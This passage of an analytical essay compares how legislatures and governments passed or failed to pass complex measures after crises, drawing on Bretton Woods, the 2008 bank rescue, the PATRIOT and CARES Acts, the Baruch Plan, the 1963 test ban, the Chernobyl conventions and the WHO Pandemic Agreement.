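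Another opponent, Howard Buffett of Nebraska, listed the "complicated character of the plans" among his objections. Few members seem to have voted no for that reason. *Debate and Vote on Bretton Woods Agreements Act* (1945) records that one Pennsylvania Democrat supported the proposals because he trusted the government and private experts who had endorsed them. In the same debate, Smith denounced the Treasury's "colossal propaganda program". Jessie Sumner of Illinois moved to join the Bank without the Fund, but the House rejected her amendment by 120 votes to 18. The articles admitted only members of the Fund to the Bank, which protected the Fund, the less popular of the two.

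All 18 votes against the bill on 7 June came from Republicans, but 138 other Republicans voted for it. TIME attributed the margin to the Treasury's educational work, Speaker Sam Rayburn's skilful management, and second thoughts among Republican leaders.

Treasury officials worried more about delay in the Senate than about defeat. Senate leaders wanted to delay the bill during public hearings on another measure, apparently the United Nations Charter. In a conversation recorded in *Morgenthau Diaries*, Morgenthau predicted that a pause of four or five days would lead to another, "and the first thing you know it is out of the window". A colleague blamed Senator Robert Taft of Ohio.

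On 19 July Taft proposed that no country should use the Fund until it had removed its restrictions on current payments, a condition aimed mainly at the British Empire. Alben Barkley, the Democratic leader, replied that the amendment would kill the bill by requiring another international conference. The Senate rejected the amendment by 53 votes to 23 and a milder version by 46 to 29, then passed the bill by 61 to 16, according to *Senate Debate on Bretton Woods Enabling Legislation* (1945). The House accepted the Senate's text the next day without debate. The *Bretton Woods Agreements Act* (1945), dated 31 July, authorised the president to accept membership of the Fund and the Bank.

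Barkley's argument would help any treaty with many parties. A senator who disliked one clause of an ordinary bill could try to change it, but with this treaty he had to weigh that clause against losing the agreement altogether. A single change may upset more bargains when the text contains more of them. The legislature can still reject the whole text.

### Ratification in London

British support was weaker, even though Keynes helped write the agreement. When the House of Commons debated the Joint Statement in May 1944, the hostility to the United States sickened him. Pressnell explains that the right feared another mistake like the one in 1925, when Britain fixed its currency too high. The left feared unemployment and a repeat of the financial crisis that broke a Labour government in 1931. If the agreement united right and left, it did so mainly by reducing their objections.

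The experts agreed on the text of the money agreement before they agreed on its meaning, and Keynes nearly turned against it. After the conference he came to believe that one article might prevent Britain from restricting the use of the large sterling balances that other countries held. The British delegation's only lawyer, who had helped draft the article, found "the financial stuff very hard to understand" and was later unsure what the article meant. Edward Bernstein of the US Treasury eventually gave assurances, and British officials noticed that trade controls might offer a way round the rule. Keynes kept recommending that his government reject the Fund until mid-1945.

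The British government never held a separate parliamentary debate on the final agreements. It put them through together with an American loan of $3.75 billion, negotiated in December 1945, which its members disliked even more but could hardly refuse. Some in the Labour Party resented having to join the Fund to get the loan. Many Americans opposed the loan too. Its sponsors presented it as furthering the purposes of the Bretton Woods Act, but on 7 May 1946 a Senate motion to end debate on it tied 41 to 41, according to Voteview's *79th Congress > Senate > Vote 137*. Congress approved the loan that summer.

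The Soviet Union, by contrast, signed at Bretton Woods after winning a larger quota and an exemption on exchange rates, but did not ratify the agreement. Bernstein recalled that it made this decision after asking Washington for $10 billion soon after the war and turning down an offer of $1 billion. The Soviet government had other reasons to stay out as relations with the West worsened, so the lack of a loan may not have been decisive. Still, the power explanation seems stronger for British ratification than for the contents of the agreement. Expert consensus helps explain the Fund's rules, but Britain accepted them when it needed dollars.

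The loan soon strained the agreement because it required Britain to make sterling convertible by mid-July 1947, years earlier than the Fund's open-ended transition would have required. Britain ran short of dollars and suspended convertibility that summer. Pressnell estimates that the suspension immobilised about 40 per cent of the Fund's main resources.

### The International Trade Organization

The United States had the same advantage over Britain on trade as it did on money, but American officials did not get their way on trade. Lend-lease gave them great leverage, yet they obtained only a promise to work towards ending discrimination, and imperial preference survived the war. Congress then would not accept the charter that American officials had helped write. American power can therefore explain the outcome only if the power of Congress is considered separately from that of the officials.

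A lack of expert consensus is a poor explanation for the trade charter's failure. In September and October 1943, during the same Washington talks that nearly settled the Fund, British and American experts agreed on a set of trade principles, drawn largely from proposals by the British economist James Meade. Pressnell writes that politicians on both sides soon retreated under pressure from interest groups, notably farmers. He dates the real deadlock over trade to this retreat, two years later than Ikenberry does. If he is right, the experts reached agreement on both money and trade, and politicians abandoned the trade agreement, so the experts did not simply give up on trade to work on money. The consensus on trade was shallower, though. Keynes was intensely sceptical of Meade's proposals and wanted to keep direct controls on imports.

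Negotiators nevertheless returned to trade after the war. In October 1947 governments meeting at Geneva signed the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which they expected the International Trade Organization (ITO) to take over. The Havana Charter followed five months later. In a review of the postwar economic order, the Carnegie Endowment blames opposition in Congress and the British Parliament for the failure of this more ambitious plan. The Truman administration gave up seeking congressional approval in December 1950.

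Exceptions in the trade charter might have hurt its chances, since an agreement full of them offers less to those who want firm rules, but they don't alone explain why it failed and the money agreement passed. During the Geneva talks, American negotiators pressed for early limits on discrimination. A senior British minister refused because he knew Britain would have to disregard them at once, and he said that a vague compromise "would be a hoax". Britain signed only after the negotiators relaxed the conditions. But the Fund had comparable exceptions, including a transition with no end date, and the Senate voted to keep them when Taft attacked them. Exceptions may have done more harm to the charter if American exporters thought other countries would use them while the United States kept to the rules.

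Timing mattered more. Congress voted on Bretton Woods within eleven weeks of the German surrender, and several members supported it as a step towards lasting peace. The Havana Charter was not ready until almost three years after the war, and by then the Marshall Plan and the conflict with the Soviet Union dominated American foreign policy. Morgenthau feared a delay of only a few days, which suggests that supporters thought the chance could pass quickly.

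Timing cannot explain the retreat on trade in late 1943, because the war was still on and the Fund's negotiators were moving towards their Joint Statement. Trade had already run into trouble because the people it would hurt could see how. A farmer could tell that a lower tariff would bring in cheaper foreign crops, but he would have found it much harder to work out how the Fund's rule on currency purchases affected him. Pressnell also points out practical reasons for trade to go more slowly. Many countries had to bargain over many products, and it made sense to stabilise currencies first so that governments could not replace tariffs with currency restrictions.

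Domestic interests therefore seem to be the most important difference between the two agreements, and the delay they helped cause further hurt the charter's chances. One such pair cannot prove this, especially since the two differed in so many ways. But the comparison is evidence against the idea that expert agreement is enough to get a detailed text through a legislature.

The GATT survived because it did not need a new vote in the US Congress. Truman joined it under tariff-cutting powers that Congress had already granted. It covered less than the charter, which gives the simplicity claim some support, but it was hardly simple, since it included long schedules of tariffs on individual goods.

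## Adding provisions to win votes: emergency laws passed in days or weeks

Congress took a year to approve the Bretton Woods agreements after the conference, but it has also passed long, varied laws within days or weeks of a shock. Examples include the USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001, the bank rescue of October 2008 and the CARES Act of March 2020. These laws count against the simplicity claim, which should be strongest in the acute phase of a crisis, when legislators have little time. In each case, congressional leaders relied on bundling, joining separate provisions in one bill so that members had to accept or reject them together.

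### The Treasury's memo and its three-page request

In the spring of 2008, around the time Bear Stearns collapsed, Treasury officials Neel Kashkari and Phillip Swagel wrote a memo called "Break the Glass: Bank Recapitalization Plan" to prepare for a worse crisis. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson took it to Ben Bernanke of the Federal Reserve that April, according to Bank Director's *Break the Glass*. Swagel (2009) recalls that the memo went through more than a dozen versions. Under the plan, the government could buy the banks' bad mortgage assets, insure them, buy stakes in the banks, or refinance risky mortgages with a public guarantee. Kashkari and Swagel had in mind a fund of $500 billion.

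All of these options needed a vote in Congress, and the Treasury did not ask for one. The economy was still growing, and Swagel thought it "unimaginable" that Congress would agree. Paulson could ask only by announcing that the financial system was close to collapse, and by then it might be too late. The Treasury had therefore worked out its options but done little to prepare legislators for them.

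Two days after Lehman Brothers failed that September, Paulson told his staff that any response had to be simple enough for markets to understand, large enough to be decisive, and explicitly approved by Congress. The staff went back to the options from the spring. On Saturday 20 September the Treasury sent Congress a three-page request for $700 billion to buy mortgage-related assets on whatever terms the secretary chose. One section would have barred any court or agency from reviewing his decisions.

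The brevity of the Treasury's proposal became a reason to object to it, which would be surprising if simple proposals did best in a crisis. Swagel says that the Treasury meant the proposal as a starting point but calls its sparseness "a communications mistake". Legislators wanted clauses on oversight and executive pay, much as the atomic scientists had wanted clauses that the May–Johnson bill lacked.

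gabsherm, in *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, a post on AI policy, cites the rescue as evidence for drafting proposals early and says that the Treasury had written the three pages months before the crisis. This seems to confuse the request with the spring memo. The memo gave officials a set of choices, but it was not a bill, and they wrote the request in a few days.

### From three pages to 451

Congress kept the sum and the power to buy assets but added oversight and conditions. The Treasury would get $350 billion at first and the rest later. A new inspector general, a congressional panel and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the federal audit office, would monitor its spending. Treasury staff joked that more people would work on oversight than on the programme. Negotiators also added modest limits on executive pay and required firms that sold assets to give the government warrants,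 which are rights to buy shares later at a set price.

House leaders allowed no amendments to the 2008 bailout bill. The Rules Committee's record, *Providing for the consideration of the Senate amendment to H.R. 3997* (2008), shows that the committee refused even a single amendment from the Republican leader. The House accepted these terms by 220 to 198, with only 11 Republicans in favour, according to ProPublica's *House Vote 671*. It then rejected the bill on 29 September by 228 to 205. The S&P 500 fell 8.8 per cent that day, according to ThinkAdvisor's *House Rejects Bailout Bill* (2008).

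Strong control of procedure brought the first bill to a vote but did not produce a majority. Binder and Spindel (2008) argued that members voted for their own electoral safety even though the leaders had asked them to vote for the nation's financial welfare. Of the 41 incumbents in most danger of losing their seats, only nine supported the bill.

Senate leaders then put the rescue into a House bill on insurance for mental illness and added many other provisions. The Senate passed it by 74 votes to 25 on 1 October. The House approved it two days later by 263 to 171, and President Bush signed it the same day. According to Credit Slips' *Senate Bailout Bill*, the Treasury's request filled two and a half pages, the bill the House rejected filled 110, and the Senate's version filled 451. The post argues that the additional 341 pages had nothing to do with the rescue and that the core of the plan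 had barely changed.

One addition did concern banks, since it let the government insure deposits up to $250,000 instead of $100,000. The others included:

- a year's protection for middle-income households from the alternative minimum tax
- tax credits for solar power, wind power and business research
- tax relief for victims of recent natural disasters
- $3.3 billion for rural counties that had lost income from timber sales
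- a requirement that health insurers treat mental illness more like other illnesses

ProPublica also listed tax breaks for Hollywood producers, stock-car racetracks, rum makers and manufacturers of toy wooden arrows. These breaks drew much of the ridicule, though they accounted for little of the money. Inter Press Service put them at $2 million for arrows, $100 million for racetracks and $192 million for rum. Together, these three came to about 0.2 per cent of the $150 billion in added tax breaks that The Washington Times (2008) reported.

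Much of the added text was already familiar to the House. *Switchers and Sustainers* (Flynn, 2009) notes that it had recently passed separate bills on mental health (376 to 47), the alternative minimum tax (393 to 30) and disaster relief (419 to 4). But *Minnesota senators help pass bailout bill* (MPR News, 2008) points out that earlier mental health bills had failed to become law. Their supporters could now attach the provisions to the rescue bill, which the president was certain to sign.

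### Whether the additions changed the votes

Fifty-eight members switched from no to yes, when twelve would have been enough to pass the bill. Both the added provisions and the fall in share prices may have changed votes, but they came so close together that their effects are hard to separate.

Members cited both the market's fall and the added provisions. Howard Coble, a North Carolina Republican, said calls to his office had run nine to one against the rescue and reversed after the market fell. Other Republicans mentioned the tax breaks and the deposit insurance. Jim Ramstad of Minnesota had voted no, but the revised bill included his own mental health legislation, and he would have had to vote against that to vote no again. According to Flynn, Ramstad spoke only about mental health in the debate.

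Some members switched their votes because of assurances rather than changes to the bill. Barney Frank answered Democrats' questions on the House floor to put on record what Congress intended, including that the Treasury should use some of the money to prevent foreclosures. Donna Edwards of Maryland said Barack Obama, then the Democratic presidential candidate, had promised her he would work to let bankruptcy courts deal with home mortgages.

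Flynn tested whether the additions attracted votes. Of the 228 members who opposed the first bill, 112 had earlier voted for an energy and tax bill that the Senate attached to the second. Thirty-six of those 112 (32 per cent) switched to supporting the second bill, compared with 22 of the other 116 (19 per cent). The difference suggests that the additions won votes, but the effect was not statistically significant once he controlled for party, ideology, the competitiveness of the district and local foreclosures, so his conclusion that the results confirm his hypothesis is too strong.

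Ramírez, in *The $700 Billion Bailout*, found that donations from the American Bankers Association made members more likely to switch their votes, at least if they were less powerful. The association mostly represented small and medium-sized banks and had lobbied for the higher limit on deposit insurance. The effect of donations shrank as legislators' power rose and disappeared at a score of 28 on an index that ran from about 0 to 100. About 80 per cent of members scored below 28. Mian, Sufi and Trebbi (2008), in *The Political Economy of the U.S. Mortgage Default Crisis*, also found that constituents' interests and special interests influenced voting during the crisis.

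Ramírez argues that the market fall cannot explain why some members switched and others did not. But the same shock can sway people who were already close to changing their minds but not the rest. *Is that a $700 billion bazooka in your pocket?* (Good Authority, 2008) says that both the additions and the market probably mattered, which seems right.

The votes are clearer evidence about the effect of length. The bill became four times as long and gained 58 supporters. One member, Jim McDermott of Washington, switched from yes to no, and he blamed the Senate Republicans' changes. If length itself had put members off, more of them should have switched to no.

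### The USA PATRIOT Act

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act within 45 days of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its ten titles expanded surveillance, tightened money-laundering rules and changed parts of immigration and criminal law.

gabsherm describes the backbone of the act as surveillance proposals that had been waiting for enough political will. The post gives no examples, but some are easy to find. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, the Clinton administration asked for wider use of roving wiretaps, which follow a suspect from one telephone to another. Congress left this out of its antiterrorism law of 1996. The 2001 act allowed roving wiretaps in intelligence investigations. A House committee had also approved a bill against money laundering in 2000, which went no further. In 2001 Senate Democrats insisted that the package cover the subject.

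Attorney General John Ashcroft sent Congress a draft eight days after the attacks. The House Judiciary Committee rewrote it and approved the new version by 36 votes to 0. But on 12 October, House leaders replaced the committee's text with one much closer to the Senate's, and the House passed it that day. Negotiators from the two chambers settled their differences informally, and sponsors introduced the final bill on 23 October. The House passed it the next day by 357 votes to 66, under a procedure that allowed no amendments, and the Senate passed it on 25 October by 98 to 1.

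The bill was about 340 pages long. At two minutes a page, a member would have needed more than eleven hours to read it. Understanding it also required consulting older laws, because many clauses only inserted or deleted words in them. Probably few members read the whole text, though nobody recorded how many did. Members had voted on a similar bill twelve days earlier, so their staff had some chance to study most of the new text.

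Negotiators reassured doubtful members by putting a time limit on some of the powers. More than a dozen surveillance provisions would expire at the end of 2005 unless Congress renewed them. Romano recommends the same safeguard for financial laws. Congress later made most of the provisions permanent.

### The CARES Act

Congress passed two smaller pandemic laws in March 2020, the first worth about $8 billion, before the $2.2 trillion CARES Act. Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader in the Senate, divided the drafting of the CARES Act among groups of senators. One group worked on small-business loans and others on health care, airlines and payments to households. On 19 March he combined the Republican proposals into a bill of about 250 pages. Democrats then bargained with the groups and twice blocked the bill in procedural votes, while party leaders and the Treasury settled the largest disputes.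 The Senate passed the final bill, about 880 pages long, by 96 votes to 0 on 25 March, and the House approved it by voice vote two days later.

Drafting the parts of a bill in parallel saves a lot of time. If five groups need four days each, they take twenty days working one after another but four working at once, plus a day or two to join the texts. This is possible only when the parts don't depend much on one another. For example, the senators who wrote the small-business loan provisions did not need to know how much hospitals would receive.

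Republicans proposed a $500 billion Treasury fund to support important industries, and Democrats attacked the proposal as a "slush fund". In the final text, Congress gave the Treasury $454 billion of this on condition that it invest the money in lending programmes run by the Federal Reserve, so neither the Treasury nor the Federal Reserve could run the programmes alone. Negotiators devised this new arrangement in days, but they relied on emergency lending methods that the Federal Reserve had developed in 2008.

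The act also changed how the government regulates non-prescription medicines, a reform that had been before Congress for years, and gave $25 million to the Kennedy Center, an arts venue in Washington.

### Why members vote for texts they have not read

Members of Congress can vote on a long bill without understanding all of it if they rely on a short description and on people they trust. In 2008 the bill was described as a rescue that would stop the financial panic, and in 2020 as help for people and businesses during the shutdown. Party leaders, committee members and the administration vouched for the rest of each bill.

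Members also check the few clauses they care about. ProPublica reported that lawmakers from Washington state liked the money for rural schools in the 2008 bill, and that the tax deduction for states that relied on sales taxes might appeal to southerners. Steve King, an Iowa Republican who still planned to vote no, said leaders had probably added "enough sweeteners" to win.

Adding a provision helps a bill pass if it wins more votes than it loses. Suppose a bill is 12 votes short, and leaders add eight provisions that each win three members and lose one. The longer bill has 16 more votes, enough to pass. Leaders can choose provisions that help, whereas adding them at random could easily lose votes.

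They also have to keep the package together. In October 2008 Steven LaTourette, an Ohio Republican, wanted to cut the rescue to $250 billion and remove some of the tax breaks. Twenty Republicans joined the Democrats in a procedural vote that stopped him from offering his amendment. If the amendment had passed, members who had switched to supporting the bill for those tax breaks might have switched back.

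### Where bundling breaks down

Hurried drafting can produce clauses that undermine a law's purpose. Congressional staff insisted on a rule in the 2008 law against "unjust enrichment", which stopped the Treasury from paying more for a mortgage security than the seller had paid. The programme was meant to move such securities out of banks, but the rule gave other investors less reason to buy them. A hedge fund that bought a security from a bank for $40 before the programme started could not later sell it to the Treasury for $50. Swagel says the Treasury pointed out this problem and Congress ignored it.

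GAO later reported that the government sent almost 1.1 million CARES Act payments, worth nearly $1.4 billion, to people who had died. The act also added $600 a week to whatever a state paid in unemployment benefits, so a worker who had earned $500 a week and qualified for $250 from the state would receive $850. The flat sum was deliberate, because many states' old computer systems could not calculate a different supplement for each worker, though some senators complained that it was a drafting error.

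A more serious problem is that members may approve a bill based on a description that turns out to be wrong. The Treasury had presented the 2008 rescue as a plan to buy mortgage assets. On 14 October, eleven days after the vote, it announced that it would put $250 billion directly into banks, using what Davis Polk's *Emergency Economic Stabilization Act of 2008* (2008) called "extraordinary discretion". The spring memo had included this option, and the law's definition of a troubled asset was broad enough to allow it. Most members had debated a different policy, though this one may well have been better.

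The government also broadly interpreted the PATRIOT Act's section on business records and later used it to collect the telephone records of millions of Americans. James Sensenbrenner, who had introduced the final bill in the House, said in 2013 that Congress had never intended this.

Leaders also need something to offer in a bundle. In 2008 and 2020 they offered mostly borrowed money, so few voters could see a cost to themselves. In 2001 they mainly offered new powers to government agencies. Leaders would find it harder to build such a package around a law that mainly restricted powerful firms, because the firms would lose and there might be little to offer anyone else.

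Even a generous package can fail when leaders disagree. In May 2020 the House voted 208 to 199 for a successor to the CARES Act that ran to more than 1,800 pages and would have cost about $3 trillion, but the Senate never took it up. Smaller proposals can fail too. In December 2008 the House passed a bill to lend $14 billion to American carmakers, but it won only 52 of the 60 votes it needed to proceed in the Senate.

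### What depends on haste and what depends on Congress

The three emergency laws show that legislators can pass long texts containing many separate decisions without months of work, which slower cases such as Dodd–Frank cannot show. They are weaker evidence that legislators can do the same with packages whose parts depend on one another. Removing the tax break for rum would have left the rest of the 2008 rescue unchanged, whereas changing a country's quota at Bretton Woods altered several other terms. The new core of the 2008 rescue was fairly simple: a sum of money and a broad power to spend it. Most of the other pages came from bills that members already knew.

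The simplicity claim may therefore hold in a narrower form. In the acute phase, legislators can pass a long package if they assemble it from separate, familiar parts, but they will struggle to design a large, interlocking system from scratch. The Federal Reserve fund in the CARES Act is a partial exception, though it was only one part of that law.

These laws also depended on congressional leaders' power to decide which text reached the floor, prevent amendments and offer members something in return for their votes. Leaders did not need every member to agree. The 171 representatives who voted against the rescue in October 2008 could not keep their districts out of it, whereas a government that dislikes a treaty can refuse to join.

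## Cutting scope between rivals: international agreements after a shock

Governments can refuse to join a treaty, so its sponsors need the consent of every state whose participation matters. Bretton Woods is a limited guide to how rivals reach agreement, because its negotiators were wartime allies and one of them had most of the money. Rivals worry more about cheating, so they argue about verification, which is how each party checks that the others are keeping the agreement.

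### The Baruch Plan

While Congress was rewriting the domestic law on atomic energy in 1946, the US government proposed a similar monopoly for the whole world. Several people worked on both the law and the international plan, but only the law was adopted.

In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes set up a committee on the international control of atomic energy under his deputy, Dean Acheson. Its members included Vannevar Bush, James Conant and General Groves. The committee gave the work to five consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran a public electricity agency, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied the main idea. A letter of 17 March in the State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report, dates the committee's appointment to 7 January, so the scheme took about ten weeks to write, all after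 the shock.

The consultants doubted that inspectors alone could police nuclear plants run by rival governments, so they proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own or run everything dangerous, from uranium supplies to the plants that made fissionable material. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) explained how this would make cheating easier to spot. Any government with its own plutonium plant would be breaking the agreement, so inspectors would not have to prove that the plutonium was going into bombs, as they would if governments could legally run such plants.

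Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, presented the plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, his one major change concerned enforcement. The consultants had left it out to avoid suggesting that they distrusted the Soviet Union. Baruch wanted fixed penalties and wanted the five permanent members of the Security Council to give up their veto over punishment. He argued that a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which would leave no time for a long debate.

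The plan's text was short, and Baruch called it an outline and left the charter for later. The plan was complex because of the powers it gave the Authority, which would survey the world's uranium and thorium, hold a monopoly on research into atomic explosives, license smaller reactors and send its staff wherever they needed to go. These controls would begin in stages. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the system was working.

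Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a convention that simply banned making, possessing and using atomic weapons. States would destroy their bombs within three months and discuss controls afterwards. He also refused to give up the veto. His proposal was much simpler than Baruch's, but it failed just as completely. Only the Americans had bombs to destroy, and they would not destroy them without a way to check that nobody else was building any. Baruch had already said that the public would have no faith in a treaty "merely outlawing possession or use of the atomic bomb".

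Some friendly governments thought Baruch was making a mistake over the veto. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates were privately calling the clause "unrealistic" as soon as he had spoken. By the end of the year, according to Time's *The Inflexibles*, only Australia and Brazil still backed his demand for an immediate decision. He got his vote on 30 December, when the commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report reprinted in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. That vote would have been enough in a legislature, but the plan was useless without the Soviet Union, and by early 1947 it had failed.

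Dropping the veto clause would probably not have saved the plan. Gromyko said his government could not accept the proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts". Another Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that Moscow wanted to pursue its own policies "without any interference or control from the outside". *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a University of Maryland collection of Soviet documents, describes Stalin and Molotov as following the talks closely but not necessarily thinking an agreement possible or desirable. Soviet scientists were working on their own bomb, which they tested in 1949, and the plan would have let foreign surveyors into the Soviet Union while the Americans still had their weapons.

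The US Atomic Energy Act and the Baruch Plan for international control, both from 1946, make an unusually close comparison. They followed the same shock, and each called for a new body to control all fissionable material, so complexity cannot explain why only the Act was adopted. Congress could outvote the Act's opponents, whereas the Baruch Plan needed the agreement of the Soviet government, which also had far more to lose than any opponent in Washington.

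### The Limited Test Ban Treaty

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 looks like the best case for the simplicity claim. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had tried for five years to agree on a broader treaty and failed. Nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, they agreed on this one in ten days. It has only five articles.

Talks on ending nuclear tests began in Geneva in October 1958. That summer, Western and Soviet scientists had agreed on a monitoring system of 160 to 170 land posts and about ten ships. Their agreement soon broke down, because data from American underground tests suggested that small explosions would be harder to tell from earthquakes than the scientists had thought.

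A nuclear test in the atmosphere releases radioactive debris that other countries can collect outside the tester's borders, but a test deep underground may produce only a tremor. The Americans therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors, but the Soviet government regarded such visits as a cover for spying.

The idea of leaving out underground tests predated the missile crisis. In 1959 President Eisenhower suggested a ban limited to the atmosphere, and in September 1961 President Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, suggested one again. In August 1962, eight weeks before the crisis, the Americans and British offered two drafts at Geneva. One banned all tests and provided for inspections, while the other banned only tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, without inspections. The Soviet Union rejected both.

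In November 1961, the Soviet government proposed a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each country would monitor with its own instruments. It also proposed that all countries suspend underground tests until they agreed on controls. The Americans refused because they could not check whether the Soviet Union was keeping to the suspension.

On 28 October 1962, as the missile crisis ended, Kennedy wrote to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that a nuclear test ban should be a priority. They first tried for a complete ban. In December Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year on Soviet territory. The Americans wanted eight to ten, then came down to seven. The talks stalled in the spring over the number of inspections, though both governments had accepted them in principle.

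On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev announced that he would accept a test ban that left out underground tests, but he linked it to a non-aggression pact between the two military alliances in Europe. Negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and initialled a treaty on 25 July, working from the Western draft of the previous August. The Americans and British kept the pact out of the treaty by promising to discuss it with their allies. Congressional leaders gained votes for the 2008 rescue by adding provisions, but the test ban needed the consent of three governments, and adding a provision that one of them disliked could have prevented agreement.

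The first article bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It also bans underground explosions that spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. The other four articles cover amendments, ratification, withdrawal and the official languages. The treaty created no inspectorate or other organisation, so each government watched the others with its own aircraft, satellites and instruments.

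The three foreign ministers signed the treaty on 5 August, and the US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 in September. To win over the military chiefs, Kennedy promised to continue testing underground and to stay ready to resume tests in the atmosphere. These promises were not part of the treaty, so he needed nobody else's agreement to make them.

Khrushchev rejected a partial test ban in August 1962 and accepted one eleven months later. The missile crisis is the most obvious explanation, but public alarm about fallout was also growing, and his quarrel with China had become much worse, which gave him a reason to improve relations with the West.

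The two governments could agree on details when these involved nothing either side wanted to hide. In another agreement, made in June 1963, they decided to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow. An annex specified a cable route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, a backup radio circuit through Tangier, and the exchange of teleprinters.

The narrow ban stopped most of the fallout but not the arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union carried out most of their nuclear tests after 1963, underground. France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere. Governments did not complete a treaty banning all tests until 1996. That treaty, which provides for on-site inspections and more than 300 monitoring facilities, has never entered into force.

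### The two Chernobyl conventions

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced nothing until 28 April, after instruments in Sweden had detected the fallout. On 26 September, five months after the explosion, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted two conventions, one on early notification of nuclear accidents and one on assistance after them. More than fifty states signed within days.

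*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the British policy institute Chatham House, argues that the Chernobyl disaster led to binding international conventions that Cold War tensions had previously blocked. It attributes this partly to the IAEA, which gave governments a place to negotiate.

The IAEA also gave governments existing texts to negotiate from. After the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, its member states had been willing to accept only voluntary guidelines. The agency published one set in 1984, on how countries could help one another in a nuclear emergency, and another in 1985, on which events to report and what information to exchange when radioactive material crossed a border. Chernobyl made governments willing to make the contents binding, and their experts needed only four weeks in July and August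 1986 to turn the guidelines into two treaties.

The duties in these conventions are narrow. If a reactor leaks but the operators contain the radioactivity inside the plant, the government does not have to tell anyone. If a radioactive cloud may cross the border and could matter for radiation safety in another country, the government must notify the countries at risk "forthwith", directly or through the IAEA, and give the time, place and nature of the accident. The convention sets no threshold for what matters, so the government that had the accident makes the first judgement. The duty does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, although the five nuclear powers of the time said they would report them voluntarily.

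The assistance convention requires even less. A government that receives a request for help must promptly say whether it can provide any, but it may refuse. Most of the 19 articles deal with practical matters, such as who directs the foreign teams, who pays for them and what legal immunities they have.

Neither convention covers reactor design or operation, though bad design and bad operation had caused the accident, and neither provides for inspections. The Chatham House paper is right about the importance of an existing venue, but it overstates how demanding the conventions are. They addressed the Soviet government's silence in April 1986, and other governments gave up very little by promising to report their own accidents.

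Some governments had wanted binding safety standards as well. Countries with large nuclear industries resisted, as they regarded safety as a national responsibility. Serious work on a broader treaty began only after a 1991 conference, as the Soviet Union was collapsing and Western governments grew more anxious about the reactors it had built. The Convention on Nuclear Safety opened for signature in September 1994, more than eight years after the accident.

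Even the Convention on Nuclear Safety covers only civilian power stations on land, and its 35 articles state most duties in general terms. Every three years, governments report on their own reactors and question one another about the reports. A government that keeps an outdated reactor running can expect critical questions but no penalty. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, Switzerland proposed an amendment requiring countries to upgrade existing plants. In 2015 the parties adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

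### The WHO Pandemic Agreement

COVID-19 was a far greater shock than Chernobyl, but it led to a much slower agreement. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency in January 2020, but its members did not set up a negotiating body until December 2021. The body missed its first deadline, in May 2024, and finished its proposal on 16 April 2025 after 13 formal rounds, according to IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement* (2025).

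A World Health Assembly committee approved the Pandemic Agreement on 19 May 2025 by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, according to *World Health Assembly adopts historic Pandemic Agreement* (2025), a release from PAHO, the WHO's office for the Americas. The full assembly adopted the text by consensus the next day. The United States stayed out. UN Geneva's *Nations adopt historic pledge to guard against future pandemics* (2025) quotes the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy, as telling the assembly by video that "we're not going to participate in that".

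The agreement has 35 articles, many of them full of qualifications. The adopted text requires each country to strengthen its plans for preventing and detecting outbreaks, but "subject to the availability of resources" and in accordance with its own law (WHO, 2025). Another clause denies the WHO any power to order lockdowns, vaccination or travel bans.

The qualifications on surveillance resulted from hard bargaining. GHTC (2025) reports that the United States and the European Union wanted ambitious duties to watch for disease, while African governments objected that these would be expensive and unfair. Negotiators deadlocked over how to balance those duties against a system for sharing pathogens and the benefits of studying them.

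In that system, a country that found a dangerous new virus would quickly share samples and the virus's genetic sequence. Participating manufacturers would aim to give the WHO rapid access to 20 per cent of the vaccines, tests and treatments they were producing against it. They would donate at least half of this and offer the rest at affordable prices. The WHO would distribute the products according to risk and need.

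The agreement sets these figures but leaves most of the system's workings to an annex, which governments gave themselves another year to write. They also decided that nobody could sign the agreement until the assembly adopted the annex. The agreement will then need 60 ratifications to take effect.

The annex was not ready in May 2026. Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026) reported that the assembly would have to consider giving negotiators up to another year. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* describes the main dispute in July. Richer countries wanted companies and researchers to be able to use genetic sequences anonymously. But anonymous use would make it impossible to hold a company to its obligations, so developing countries would be handing over data with no guarantee of vaccines in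 return.

In September negotiators were still working on basic terms. The open questions included how to define a "pathogen with pandemic potential" and what role laboratories and sequence databases would have (Ramakrishnan 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). Negotiators had not settled whether to exclude influenza viruses, which have had a separate WHO sharing arrangement since 2011.

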